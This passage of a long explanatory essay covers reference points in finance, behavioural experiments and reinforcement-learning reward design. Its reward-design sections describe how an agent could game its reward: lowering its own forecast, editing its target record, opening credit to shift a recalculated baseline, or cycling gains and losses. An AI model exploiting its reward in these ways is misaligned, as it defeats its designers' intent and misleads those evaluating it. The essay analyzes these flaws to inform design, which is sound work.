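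Funds below their high-water mark were 15% below it on average. A fund at that distance took about 50% more risk and earned 2.3 percentage points less. Among managers not too far below, risk-taking caused an estimated four fifths of the drop in returns, and reduced effort caused the rest. So these managers were taking worse bets as well as larger ones. The 2023 version, *Bad bets*, also attributes much of the industry's poor performance to excessive risk.

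Market falls also tend to make prices more volatile, which could raise a fund's measured risk without any decision by its manager. The researchers' comparison of funds with different fee structures helps rule out this explanation, because funds with the same strategy face the same market. They conclude from it that the contract caused the behavior, not the managers' feelings about falling below a reference point.

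Managers very far below their high-water mark took less risk than those moderately below it. de Figueiredo and colleagues explain this without assuming that managers fear dismissal. In their model, extra risk lowers average returns, and a manager with almost no chance of reaching the mark gains too little from the risk to make up for that. In Braun and Roche's model, fear of dismissal also makes risk peak at a moderate distance below the mark, so we can't determine from the pattern alone which explanation is right. Fund closures could also account for some of the pattern, because managers who gamble far below the mark and lose may close their funds, leaving the more cautious managers in the data.

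Braun and Roche tested their model on funds from 1976 to 2013. When a fund was 20% below its mark, its returns over the next year were 1.92 percentage points more volatile, an increase of about 16%. As the dismissal model predicts, funds more likely to face liquidation took less risk, and their risk rose more slowly as they fell. Ray (2015), in *The Downside of High Water Marks*, also found that returns become more volatile as funds fall below the mark, and that the expected reward per unit of risk declines.

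Other studies disagree. According to Braun and Roche's review, Brown, Goetzmann and Park found no excessive risk-taking below the mark and suggested that managers care more about their reputations. Buraschi and colleagues found that funds far from their mark reduce volatility. *Delegated Portfolio Management and Risk Taking of Hedge Funds*, by contrast, reports gambling for resurrection at low fund values. Aragon and Nanda's result is the most interesting for Panageas and Westerfield's theory. They found that poorly performing funds tend to increase risk, but not if they have a high-water mark. A fund without one may not have to recover the previous year's losses before earning performance fees again, which makes the end of the year a deadline.

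These studies suggest that managers probably take more risk when they are moderately below the high-water mark, but how much more, and what they do further below it, is uncertain. The studies also provide little evidence about long shots, because most measure volatility, which increases whether a manager buys a lottery-like asset, borrows to buy ordinary shares, or sells insurance against rare disasters. The lower returns that de Figueiredo and colleagues found are better evidence that managers took bad gambles, but they do not show that those gambles had long odds.

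### A peak that limits risk

An investor can also use the peak to set a floor, by requiring that wealth never fall below a fixed fraction of its highest level so far. This rule is called a drawdown constraint. In "Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns" (1993), Grossman and Zhou worked out how to invest under it. For an investor with constant relative risk aversion who aims at long-run growth, the optimal amount to hold in the risky asset is proportional to wealth minus the floor.

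Suppose an investor's wealth peaks at 130 and the floor is 40% of that peak, or 52. The surplus over the floor is 78 at the peak and 8 when wealth is 60. If the investor puts exactly the surplus into the risky asset and the rest into cash, 60% of its wealth is at risk at the peak but only 13% at 60. The risky asset would have to fall about 90% to bring this investor from 130 to 60.

Drechsler's manager with no outside payoff follows the same rule. D then equals the dismissal level of 52, so the risky amount is proportional to the fund's value above that level. The manager is cautious because it would lose all future fees at 52, even though it has no taste for caution and no one limits its investments. Similarly, a reinforcement learner may become careful if failure ends its run and its rewards.

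This caution slows recovery. After the fall to 60, the risky asset must rise almost tenfold before the investor gets back to 130, because so little of its wealth is still invested. The floor also rises with every new peak and never comes down. If the investor's wealth had once reached 150, the floor would be 60 and the surplus zero. The investor would have to keep everything in cash, and only interest could raise its wealth above the floor.

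The guarantee also depends on being able to sell in time. Suppose a bolder investor with a wealth of 60 puts three times the surplus, or 24, at risk. If prices drop by 40% overnight, before the investor can sell, the loss is 9.6 and wealth falls to 50.4, which is below the floor.

### When a peak encourages gambling

The difference between these uses is clearest if we leave the agent's wealth at 60 and raise its past peak from 130 to 150.

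| How the peak is used | Peak of 130 | Peak of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference point on the exponential curve | Stakes all 60 if the chance of reaching the peak is at least 0.31 | Stakes all 60 if the chance is at least 0.24 |
| Level for earning fees, contract about to end | Prefers the longest fair shot available | Prefers the longest fair shot available |
| Level for earning fees, no end date or dismissal | Constant risky share | Same constant share |
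| Source of a floor at 40% of the peak | Puts 8 at risk | Puts nothing at risk |

A higher peak makes some agents accept longer odds and others stop taking risks. An agent is more likely to gamble if it benefits from getting back to the peak or beyond it and loses little by falling further. If a further fall would take away something it still has, such as years of future fees or the right to go on investing, the agent is more likely to be cautious.

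A hedge fund contract can both encourage and discourage risk, since the high-water mark is above the fund's value and the dismissal point is below it. Which matters more depends on whether investors carry out their threat to dismiss the manager. If the fund suddenly drops to 50 and they neither dismiss the manager nor set a new limit, the manager has nothing left to protect at the old floor of 52, but the fees above 130 are as attractive as before.

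## Telling from behaviour which reference point is at work

A hedge fund's contract specifies its high-water mark, but researchers have to infer a person's reference point from what that person chooses. Those choices also depend on the shape of the person's value curve, how heavily they weigh losses, and what they believe about the odds.

### Different agents, same choices

Suppose two agents each have 60 and share the exponential value curve, but one compares itself with 100 and the other with 130. Both will accept a gamble that leaves them with either 100 or nothing if the chance of winning is at least 0.48. Neither can end above its reference point, and this curve has the same proportional bend throughout the loss domain, so an observer can't tell from their choices how far below the reference point each agent is.

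A gamble for 130 or nothing can distinguish an agent with a reference point of 130 from one with a reference point of 100. The first accepts the gamble at a 0.31 chance of winning, while the second requires 0.40 because it counts the last 30 as a gain, and gains matter less to it than recovered losses.

If the agents had a power curve with an exponent of 0.71, the gamble for 100 would also distinguish them, at 0.48 and 0.55. But a researcher who doesn't know the curve can't rely on that difference, so a test of a candidate reference point should offer outcomes above and below it.

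Even then, other traits can produce the same behaviour as a change of reference point. Suppose a third agent compares itself with 100 but weighs a loss only 0.74 times as heavily as an equal gain. It requires a chance of 0.48 to gamble for 100 and 0.31 to gamble for 130, the same as the agent whose reference point is 130. Curvature and beliefs can also mislead a researcher. With a flatter curve (280 in the formula instead of 100), an agent with a reference point of 130 would require a chance of 0.40 to gamble for 130. With the original curve, it would require a stated chance of 0.41 if it thought it would win only three quarters as often as the experimenter said.

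Small bets close to each candidate reference point are more informative. In the last two rows of the table, the agent chooses between a sure amount and a bet that pays 10 more or 10 less than that amount. The figures are the smallest chances of winning at which the agent takes the bet.

| Choice | Reference point 100, loss aversion 2.25 | Reference point 130, loss aversion 2.25 | Reference point 100, loss aversion 0.74 |
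|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 60, or gamble for 100 or 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Keep 60, or gamble for 130 or 0 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Take 100, or gamble for 110 or 90 | 0.69 | 0.475 | 0.43 |
| Take 130, or gamble for 140 or 120 | 0.525 | 0.69 | 0.525 |

A loss-averse agent becomes much more cautious when a small bet could leave it on either side of its reference point, while an agent that weighs gains more heavily than losses becomes bolder there. An agent that weighs both equally gives little sign of where its reference point is, because the win probability it requires changes only slightly, from 0.475 below the reference point to 0.50 at it and 0.525 above it.

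### Fitting a rule to each person

Baillon and colleagues asked which of six rules best explained each person's choices. Their 139 subjects, students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova, each made 70 choices between two options with up to four possible payoffs. Each subject had a one-in-three chance of playing out one choice for real. Those who did won 330 lei on average, more than half the average weekly wage, and two won about a full week's wage.

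The table applies the six rules to the earlier example, a choice between a gamble that pays 100 or nothing with equal probability and one that pays 75 with probability one quarter and 25 otherwise. The shares are median estimates.

| Rule | Reference point in the example | Share of subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo, meaning no winnings beyond the participation fee | 0 | 30% |
| Highest sure amount | 25 | 30% |
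| Smaller of the two top prizes | 75 | 10% |
| Most likely payoff | 25 | 1% |
| Average payoff of each gamble | 50 for one, 37.5 for the other | 6% |
| Each gamble itself, with all its payoffs | Several levels | 20% |

A person finds the highest sure amount by comparing the worst payoff of each option and picking the better one. The last rule is a version of Kőszegi and Rabin's expectations model.

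Baillon and colleagues estimated each person's curvature, loss aversion and distortion of probabilities together with their rule, to separate the rules from these other traits. They assumed that people resemble one another somewhat, which keeps a few erratic answers from dominating a person's estimates. They could assign 107 people to one rule with a probability of at least 50%. The model correctly predicted about 70% of the choices left out of the estimation, roughly the rate at which subjects repeated their answer when asked the same question twice.

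The share of people assigned to the status quo is hard to interpret because every payoff was positive. No outcome fell below this reference point, so the experiment couldn't show whether people treated it as the boundary between gains and losses. Someone with no reference point would also count as using the status quo. Of the 43 people assigned to it, 12 behaved as expected utility theory predicts. The others distorted probabilities, which doesn't require a reference point either.

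The evidence for the highest sure amount as the reference point is better, because many choices had payoffs both above and below it. An agent that used this reference point would have no motive to gamble for resurrection whenever it could keep what it has. If it is choosing between its present 60 and a gamble for 130 or nothing, the highest sure amount is 60, so it has no loss to recover. *Reference-Point Theory* also proposes that when people choose between a sure thing and a two-outcome gamble, they compare the gamble with the sure thing.

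However, the Moldovan subjects had not just had a loss. Baillon and colleagues also left out goals and earlier choices as reference points, because these would have required information beyond the payoffs and probabilities on offer. We therefore can't use their shares of subjects for each reference point to estimate how many people, after a loss, compare themselves with a starting point, a past peak or a target.

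The researchers conclude that at most 20% of subjects used an expectations-based reference point, although the median estimates for the two rules of this kind add up to 26%. The estimates also depend on how the model treats probabilities. When the researchers assumed that people using these two rules did not distort probabilities, the share using each gamble itself as the reference point fell from 20% to 10%, and the share using the highest sure amount rose from 30% to 44%. Across the versions of the model they compared, either the status quo or the highest sure amount was the best-fitting reference point for 60% to 75% of subjects.

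The median loss aversion coefficient was 2.24 among people classified as using the highest sure amount as their reference point, but only 0.50 among those classified as using the smaller top prize. A high reference point and a low weight on losses can produce similar choices, so it is uncertain which group a given person belongs to.

People may not use reference points in such choices at all. Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, examined the same data with a set of simple rules that compare the options directly. One rule is to choose the option that wins the most striking comparison of payoffs, and another is to avoid the largest possible regret. A fitted model fails the test if a few such rules account for a person's actual choices better than they would account for choices generated by the model. Standard prospect theory failed at the 5% level for 14% of subjects. The model with a reference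 point rule for each person failed for only 1.4%, or two people.

Reference points can therefore account for most of what the simpler rules capture in these data. But those rules capture little. On a scale from 0 to 1, their fit was only 0.015 above the minimum that Seror's method guarantees for any set of choices. The test does not show whether people compare each payoff with a reference point or with the other payoffs.

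### Changing one candidate at a time

An experimenter can also move one candidate reference point and see whether behaviour changes. *An Approach to Testing Reference Points* (Rees-Jones and Wang, 2022) turns this into an exact prediction. If every payoff and the candidate reference point rise by 10, all gains and losses stay the same, so choices should too. If choices change, the candidate was not the reference point. The test requires few assumptions about the value curve and allows for differences between people.

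Passing this test is weak evidence if the payoffs don't straddle the reference point. An agent with a reference point of 130 and an exponential curve makes the same choice between 60 and a gamble that pays 100 or nothing when every payoff rises by 10, so a candidate reference point that had no influence on the agent would also pass. The experimenter therefore needs to check that raising the payoffs alone changes choices. Wang (2025), in *Using Equivalent Offsets to Test Reference Dependence*, registered a plan to apply the method to an effort task, an investment game and choices between lotteries.

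Most experiments of this kind have tried to move people's expectations, and their results conflict. Heffetz describes one by Ericson and Fuster in which 45 people each received a mug. A coin toss set the chance that they could later swap it for a pen. Of those with a 10% chance, 77% chose to keep the mug, compared with 43% of those with a 90% chance. This fits the idea that people grow attached to what they expect to keep.

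But the pattern was reversed in an earlier version with 63 people, where 38% kept the mug when a swap was unlikely and 71% kept it when a swap was likely. Those subjects had not seen that their odds of a swap were random, so they may have taken the odds as a hint about the mug's value.

Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, removed ownership from the experiment. A coin toss assigned each of 102 people a mug or a pen. Some had a 99% chance of receiving the assigned item whatever they chose, and the others had a 1% chance. People favored their assigned item, but no more strongly when they were almost certain to receive it. In a second experiment with 434 people, the differences were small and often opposite to the theory's prediction.

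### When some people prefer gains to losses

Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for these conflicts in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*. Earlier researchers assumed that everyone was loss averse. But people who weigh gains more heavily than losses should respond to a change in expectations in the opposite way to loss-averse people, so the average response could be close to zero even if everyone judged outcomes by their expectations. To check this, the team measured how each of 1,524 people weighed gains and losses, then changed their expectations. About a quarter gave more weight to gains.

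In one of the two experiments, 1,024 people in Bonn received an object, such as a thermos or a set of pens, and chose whether to swap it for another. For some, the choice was final. The others had a 50% chance of being made to swap even if they chose to keep their object. If they tried to keep it, they couldn't know which object they would take home, and either way they would lose one they had half expected to get. They could avoid this by choosing to swap, which guaranteed them the other object.

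In the model, a person with a loss-aversion coefficient of 1.5 who may be forced to swap an object tries to keep it only if they value it at least 1.67 times as much as the other one. A person with a coefficient of 0.5 tries to keep it if they value it at least 0.6 times as much. When the choice is final, both people choose the object they value more.

On average, the threat of a forced swap made no difference, with about 38% choosing to swap in both conditions. But the effect depended on each person's loss-aversion coefficient, which the researchers had estimated from ratings of a different pair of objects. According to the fitted relationship, the threat made people with a coefficient of 0.5 about 23 percentage points less likely to swap, and people with a coefficient of 2.5 about 21 points more likely. An experimenter who looked only at the average would have concluded that expectations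 didn't matter, as Goette and colleagues did in the forced-exchange experiments described earlier.

The quarter of subjects who weighed gains more heavily than losses can't by themselves explain why the average response was zero. The theory predicts that the response changes direction at a loss-aversion coefficient of 1, but in the data it changed at about 1.5. The median coefficient was 1.34, so many mildly loss-averse people also responded in the direction predicted for people who weigh gains more heavily. Campos-Mercade and colleagues suggest that measurement error or other influences, such as the status quo, may explain the discrepancy.

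The status quo could also explain part of the observed pattern. Even when the choice was final, people with higher coefficients were less likely to swap, as one would expect if they compared outcomes with the object they already had. The version of the model used for the predictions rules out this link, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the difference in responses between people with high and low coefficients. But attachment to the status quo can't explain why people with higher coefficients were more willing to swap when a swap might be forced, so that part of the result supports expectations as the reference point.

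In the other experiment, 500 subjects in San Diego decided how many rows of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had an even chance of earning $0.20 a row. Otherwise, they received either $20 or nothing, regardless of how much they had transcribed. Raising the chance of the $20 from 5% to 45%, and lowering the chance of nothing by the same amount, should make loss-averse people work more, because low earnings would then fall short of what they expected. Effort rose by about 26% on average, and by more among more loss-averse people. People who preferred gains should have worked less, but on average they worked slightly more.

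Measuring attitudes first doesn't fully solve the identification problem, because measuring them requires an assumption about the reference point. In the transcription experiment, the researchers assumed that people compared their pay with what they expected. In the exchange experiment, they assumed that people compared both objects with the one in front of them. Campos-Mercade and colleagues argue that wrong assumptions would weaken the link between measured attitudes and later responses, not create it. Their argument is persuasive for the exchange experiment, where the later choice involved different objects.

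The San Diego subjects also chose between money lotteries, which gave a simpler measure of how they weighed losses. Their choices again suggested that about a quarter of them preferred gains, but this measure was only weakly correlated with the one based on effort (0.09), and it didn't predict whose effort would respond to the change in expectations. How a person weighs losses may depend on the task, so a researcher should measure it in the task where they want to find the reference point.

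### Why the two approaches disagree about expectations

In Moldova, Baillon and colleagues found few people who used their expectations as a reference point, whereas Campos-Mercade and colleagues found that expectations affect behaviour in two settings. Differences in loss aversion can't explain the disagreement, because Baillon and colleagues already allowed each person to have a different loss-aversion coefficient.

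A better explanation is that the studies measure different things. The Moldovan study identified the rule that best fit each person's choices, while the experiments in Bonn and San Diego tested whether expectations had any influence. Someone whose reference point depends mostly on the status quo and partly on expectations would be classified as using the status quo in the Moldovan study, but would still respond to a change in expectations. This fits the San Diego results, where loss-averse people responded in the predicted direction but less strongly than the theory implied.

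The subjects also had different opportunities to form expectations. The Moldovan subjects made 70 choices in about half an hour, each with new payoffs. The San Diego subjects who worked for uncertain pay did not learn their rate until they had finished, so they had time to get used to the range of possible earnings. Both studies used a version of Kőszegi and Rabin's theory intended for decisions made long before the outcome. But the people in Bonn had only a few minutes, so timing can't be the whole explanation.

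The rules can also give the same reference point. When one option is certain, its payoff is both the highest sure amount and what someone who plans to take that option expects. Only eight of the 70 Moldovan choices included a certain option, so this overlap probably explains little of the low share for expectations. It matters more for gambling after a loss, because one option is often to keep one's present wealth for certain.

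One way to settle the question would be to randomly assign people different payoffs to expect, let them spend time expecting those payoffs, and then give them the Moldovan choices. If expectations still had little effect, the difference between tasks would be the more likely explanation.

### Looking for jumps and bunching

Researchers can also look for an abrupt change in behavior at a possible reference point, such as the cluster of marathon times just under four hours or the jump in share sales above a past peak. They need to know little about the rest of the value curve, because only the location of the change matters. But people can be drawn to a particular number for reasons unrelated to gains and losses.

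Heffetz makes this objection to an influential experiment by Abeler and colleagues. They paid 120 people to count zeros in tables for as long as they liked. Each person had an even chance of receiving their earnings and otherwise received a fixed payment, which was €3 for some and €7 for others. People worked longer when the fixed payment was €7. If they expected that payment, stopping with less would have felt like a loss. But they might also have taken the €7 as a hint about how much work the experimenters wanted, which would produce both the extra effort and a cluster of people stopping when their earnings reached €7.

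A later experiment by Gneezy, Goette and colleagues largely removed the hint by telling everyone about the same two fixed payments, $0 and $14, and changing only their probabilities. Effort fell sharply when the chance of $14 rose from one eighth to two eighths, but at three eighths it was slightly higher than at one eighth. Heffetz knows of no model that explains this. When another team repeated the original experiment with 318 people, the effect was 36% as large and not statistically significant.

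Subjects in the San Diego transcription experiment also all saw the same fixed payments, and their effort rose with the chance of the larger one. However, each subject decided under both sets of odds, so they could see what had changed. The results were similar but less precise when the researchers compared different people's first decisions.

A lack of bunching doesn't rule out a reference point. If each investor compares a share's price with what they paid for it, no single price will stand out in the combined data. The bunching appears only when the researcher measures each price relative to that investor's purchase price. Even then, it may be small if some investors are loss averse and others give more weight to gains than to losses.

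### Several reference points at once

Terzi, Koedijk and colleagues (2016), in *Reference Point Heterogeneity*, looked for changes in risk-taking at several values that might serve as reference points. In each of 60 rounds, 163 students in Tilburg compared an even chance of a prize or nothing with eight sure amounts. The students knew the average earnings in all experiments at the laboratory and the amount the experimenter expected them to earn. They also knew what others had earned in earlier sessions or what their peers were expected to earn.

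One student valued gambles at more than their average payoff when that average was below the laboratory's usual earnings, and at less when it was above them. A curve that is convex for losses and concave for gains predicts this pattern. The laboratory's average was most often the best-fitting reference point, followed by the experimenter's expectation for that student. A sizable share of students had more than one reference point. An unexpected bonus worth half the students' starting balance didn't change which reference point fit them best.

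Another 38% valued every gamble at a constant percentage of its average payoff, 92% on average. Terzi and colleagues treat this as a rule of thumb and find no sign of a reference point within the range they tested, though they can't exclude one at zero. But with a power value function, someone who compares the prize with the sure amount on offer would also value gambles at a constant percentage. If the sure amount is x and the prize is y, they are indifferent when

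(y − x)^α = loss-aversion coefficient × x^α

Here α is the exponent. The equation fixes the ratio of x to y, so the percentage is the same for every prize. A reference point at zero also gives a constant percentage. These students may therefore have used the two rules that Baillon and colleagues found most common.

The reference point can also change during a task. In *Aspirations as reference points*, 172 people stated an aspiration and then made six risky decisions in a row. Their aspiration was their main reference point in the early decisions, but their starting wealth became more important in the later ones. Pooling all six decisions would make it look as if people used both throughout.

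An agent with two reference points may combine them into one or compare each outcome with both. Suppose it gives equal weight to its present 60 and its past peak of 130. If it averages them, it has a single reference point of 95. If it compares each outcome with both and averages the resulting values, its value curve has kinks at 60 and 130. We can tell the two kinds of agent apart by offering them small bets. The table gives the smallest chance of winning at which each would swap a sure amount for a bet that pays 10 more or 10 less.

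| Sure amount | Single reference point of 95 | Separate comparisons with 60 and 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.475 | 0.60 |
| 95 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 130 | 0.525 | 0.65 |

The agent with a single reference point is most cautious around 95, a level it may never have held. The agent that makes both comparisons is cautious around 60 and 130 but close to neutral in between. Combined data from many people can't reveal this difference, because a group in which half the people use 60 and half use 130 would also be cautious in both places. So the researcher needs enough choices from each person, but people get tired or start to remember their earlier answers.

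### What a tester could vary in an artificial agent

Once a person has risen to 130, an experimenter can only compare them with someone else who hasn't, and that other person may have a different value curve and weigh losses differently. With an artificial agent, a tester could copy the agent and change one part of its record. For example, every copy could have 60 now, while half have a recorded peak of 130 and half a peak of 70. Since the copies would otherwise be identical, opposite responses from different individuals couldn't cancel out as they did in Bonn.

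The tester could vary the agent's target and its forecast in the same way, in every combination. The tester could also offer the agent thousands of small bets at different levels, restoring it to its saved state after each choice so that it doesn't tire or adapt. To measure how fast the agent adapts, the tester could let different copies run for 1, 10 or 100 periods after a loss before offering them the same gamble.

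Some candidate reference points could be ruled out without observing any of the agent's choices. If an agent receives only its present wealth as input and has no memory, its past peak wealth can't affect what it does. This argument fails if another input, such as a list of recent transactions, indirectly reveals the peak.

An agent whose record shows a rise from 100 to 130 might accept worse stated odds because it infers that gambling pays, not because it compares itself with its past peak. To check this, the tester could compare a record in which the agent won the 30 with one in which it was given the 30. If only the winnings made it bolder, its beliefs about the odds would explain this better than its past peak. Edited records could also be unlike anything the agent met in training, so its response to them might not show how it behaves in normal use.

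Even a clear result would show only that the peak affects the agent's choices. The agent might gamble when it is below its peak because its reward function treats the shortfall as a loss, or because it earns nothing until it passes the peak, like a fund manager whose contract is about to end. Its designer could tell which by reading the reward function.

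## Choosing the reference point in a reward function

A reward function is a rule that gives an agent a number after each step. The return is the sum of those numbers over a run, often with later ones counting for less. Training adjusts the agent to increase its return.

Researchers have to infer a person's reference point, but the designer of an artificial agent can write one into the reward function or leave it out. The simplest way to remove the incentive to gamble after a loss is to keep the reference point and make the reward linear around it.

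### Where the reference point makes no difference

Suppose an agent has 60, and its only reward is its final wealth minus a fixed reference point. It can keep the 60 or take a fair gamble that leaves it with 130 with probability about 0.46 and nothing otherwise. With a reference point of 100, keeping the 60 earns −40, and the gamble earns either 30 or −100, which also averages −40. With a reference point of 0, both options average 60. Subtracting a fixed number lowers the reward of every option equally, so it can't change which one is best. The position of the reference point affects the choice only if the reward function has a curve or a kink.

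The same holds when rewards arrive at every step. Daswani and Leike (2015) point out in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which actions are best or how much worse the others are.

This argument assumes that the agent can't change how long the run lasts. If its reward in each of ten periods is its wealth minus 100, staying at a wealth of 60 earns −400 in total, so it would rather end the run at once. With a reference point of 0, it would earn 600 by carrying on. An agent with a linear reward may also gamble for other reasons. In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026), such agents gamble near a failure state when their situation is deteriorating.

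A fixed reference point can also affect an agent that is still learning. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) trained simple agents to find food on a grid of 49 squares, some of them hazardous. An agent earned 1 for each step it spent on the food. They compared agents that learned from this reward alone with agents that learned from the reward minus either an aspiration level or their own estimate of the action's value. They searched for the best settings for each kind of agent.

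| Average food reward | Reward alone | Minus own estimate | Minus aspiration level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put, 2,500 steps | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps, 5,000 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 |

The aspiration level helped because it made the agents explore. They initially valued every square at zero. With an aspiration level of 0.9, an empty square earned −0.9, so the agent soon valued it below the squares it hadn't tried. An agent without an aspiration level had no reason to prefer a new square to one it had already found empty.

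Dubey and colleagues report that giving agents optimistic starting estimates is not equivalent to giving them an aspiration level. But for a learner that keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state, the two are algebraically equivalent if the starting estimates are high enough. If each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1%, subtracting 0.9 from every reward has the same effect as starting every estimate at 90. So the reported difference probably depends on which starting estimates the researchers tried.

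The best aspiration level also varied, from 0.9 in the tasks above to 0.001 on a larger grid where food was harder to reach. Empty squares would meet an aspiration level of −0.1, so an agent with that level might never find the food. These agents had no convex loss region, so the experiments show how a reference point can speed up learning but don't test whether it leads to gambling.

### Six designs for the agent at 60

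The next table compares six ways of setting the reward for the agent at 60, which receives a single reward at the end of the run. The linear design gives a reward of 0.01 per unit of wealth, and the other five use the exponential value function. In the reset design, the agent's only remaining step starts at 60. In the forecast design, the agent expected 100 and can no longer revise that figure.

| Design | Convex loss region | Smallest chance accepted, all 60 staked on 130 | Win needed to risk 30 on a coin toss | Reward for earning one more unit |
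|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reward | None | 0.46 | 30 | 0.010 |
| Worst outcome, 0 | None | 0.62 | 43 | 0.005 |
| Reset at every step, now 60 | Below the start of each step | 0.67 | 88 | 0.010 |
| Own forecast, fixed at 100 | Below 100 | 0.40 | 23 | 0.015 |
| Fixed target, 150 | Below 150 | 0.31 | 23 | 0.009 |
| Running maximum, 130 | Below 130 | 0.31 | 23 | 0.011 |

Putting the reference point at the worst reachable outcome makes every outcome a gain, so the agent uses only the concave part of the curve. It will never take an unfair gamble to recover a loss, but it also turns down good bets. For example, it refuses to stake its 60 on a 0.6 chance of 130, although that bet gains 18 on average. It also has less reason to work as it gets richer, because each additional unit adds less reward.

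Most of this caution can be avoided by using the nearly straight curve mentioned earlier, which has 1,000 in the formula instead of 100. With that curve, the agent accepts a 0.48 chance, close to the fair 0.46.

The designer also has to know the worst possible outcome. Suppose the reference point is 0 but the agent can fall 100 into debt. At a debt of 50, the agent is back in a convex loss region, so it will accept a gamble that has a 0.38 chance of clearing the debt and otherwise doubles it. The designer could allow for this by lowering the reference point to −500. On the exponential curve, this changes no choice between outcomes above the old reference point, but it shrinks the differences in reward between them by a factor of about 150. A learning algorithm with noisy data might then struggle to tell good actions from bad ones.

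The designer should set the worst outcome once and not let the program recalculate it during the run. Otherwise the agent could earn reward by making worse outcomes possible. If the agent had 60 and opened a credit line that let it fall 40 into debt, the reference point would drop to −40, and the value of its wealth would rise from 0.45 to 0.63 even though it still had 60.

With a fixed target of 150, the agent gambles for the reasons given in the section on goals. If it can edit the record of its target, lowering the target to 60 is easier and earns 1.34, the same as raising its wealth to 150.

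A running maximum is harder to edit, but it gives the agent a reason to avoid temporary gains. Suppose the agent's reward in each period depends on how far it is below its highest level so far. It has 100 and could rise to 130 for one period, then spend nine periods back at 100. The rise would lower its reward by 0.58 in each of those nine periods, or 5.2 in total. Even if the agent were also rewarded for the rise itself, that would add only 0.26, so it does better to stay at 100, even though taking the gain would never leave it with less than 100. A hedge fund's high-water mark avoids this problem because the manager earns a fee for each new high and pays nothing for falling below it.

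### Resetting at every step

A reference point that resets at every step removes the desire to undo past losses, as forced settlement is meant to do for people. After falling to 60, the agent compares its next outcome with 60, so it has nothing to recover. But it is very cautious about new bets, and it still gambles when the alternative is a certain loss. Given a choice between losing 20 for certain and a gamble with a 55% chance of losing 40 and a 45% chance of losing nothing, it gambles, even though the gamble loses 22 on average.

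The reset also makes the timing of losses matter. Two losses of 20 in separate steps reduce the total reward by 0.82, while one loss of 40 reduces it by 0.74. The agent would accept a single loss of 45 in place of two separate losses of 20. An agent that manages a building might therefore put off small repairs until it can pay for them all at once, even if the delay makes them more expensive.

Several small gains, by contrast, earn more reward than one large gain of the same total size. An agent that gains 300 in steps of 1 earns a reward of 2.99, and losing the 300 in a single step subtracts 2.14. The agent is then back at its starting wealth with a net reward of 0.85. If its wealth can't rise above some limit, it can keep earning reward by repeatedly building up its wealth and destroying it.

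Replacing the curves with straight lines while keeping loss aversion removes the advantage of bunching losses, but the agent still has a reason to manipulate timing. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, a gain of 20 in one step and a loss of 20 in another add up to −25. In the same step they cancel out, so the agent benefits from delaying a loss until it has a gain to offset it. If gains and losses count equally and later rewards keep their full weight, timing no longer matters, because the changes add up to the final wealth minus the starting wealth.

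Liu He (2026), in *Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making*, gave a trading agent a piecewise-linear reward equal to the change in its portfolio's value at each step, with losses multiplied by 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3. Moderate loss aversion brought no consistent benefit, and the agent did worse at the two highest settings. But the prices were a random walk of only 200 steps, from which no strategy can profit on average, so the results are weak evidence about which reward function is better. The experiment also didn't measure when the agent took its losses.

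A slower reset changes what the agent is rewarded for. Suppose the agent spends ten periods at 130 and then returns to 100 for good, with a linear reward in each period. A fixed reference point of 100 gives a total reward of 300. If the reference point instead moves halfway to the agent's current level each period, the agent gains about 60 while at 130 and loses about 60 after returning to 100. In the long run, this design rewards lasting improvement but gives no net reward for a good period that ends.

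A designer who penalizes an agent for side effects faces a similar choice. The baseline for the penalty can be the world's starting state, or the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing in the latest step. With a starting-state baseline, the agent has a reason to repair a vase it broke, but also to put back a chair that somebody else moved. With a stepwise baseline, it has no reason to interfere with the chair, but it also has no reason to repair the vase after the step in which it broke it.

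If each further unit of damage adds less to the penalty than the last, an agent with a starting-state baseline may try a risky repair that will probably make things worse. Under the same penalty, an agent with a stepwise baseline is penalized less for breaking two vases in one step than in two. A penalty proportional to the damage avoids both problems.

### An agent judged by its own forecast

An agent that is rewarded for beating its own forecast can raise its reward by lowering the forecast. If it finishes with 60 after forecasting 100, its reward is −0.74. With the same result, the reward would be 0 if it had forecast 60 and 0.45 if it had forecast 0. It would even get a higher reward for finishing with 1 after forecasting 0 than for finishing with 60 after forecasting 100.

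Daswani and Leike describe an extreme case. They define an agent's happiness as its prediction error, the difference between how well things turn out and how well it predicted they would. Suppose the worst possible reward is −1 and each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 10%. An agent whose estimate of its future rewards is stuck at −11 then has a positive prediction error of at least 0.1 at every step. But Daswani and Leike note that it would not take any sensible actions, because its estimates would no longer distinguish good actions from bad ones.

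Low forecasts can also backfire. In another of their examples, an agent can get no reward forever, or lose 1 once and then gain 2 at every step. A pessimistic agent never tries the second option, so it is never pleasantly surprised. An optimistic agent is disappointed once, then pleasantly surprised until its estimates catch up.

Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its environment has an average prediction error of zero, whatever plan it follows. If prediction error were its only reward and its forecast always matched its current plan, it would have no reason to prefer a good plan to a bad one. With loss aversion, it could even prefer a bad one. On the exponential curve, an agent that correctly expects an even chance of 100 or 200 gets an average reward of −0.20, because half the comparisons between its result and the outcomes it expected show a gain or loss of 100, and losses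 count for more. An agent that correctly expects to end up with nothing gets 0. Kőszegi and Rabin's theory avoids this result by also counting the ordinary value of money.

*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) uses prediction error to let agents choose their own goals. The expected total of an agent's future prediction errors equals the true value of its plan minus its own estimate of that value. Gershman assumes that the estimate is frozen, or changes slowly, while the agent plans. Under linear reward, subtracting a frozen estimate, like subtracting any other fixed reference point, doesn't change which plan is best for a given goal. It does affect which goal the agent chooses, because a goal the agent already knows how to reach produces no further prediction error.

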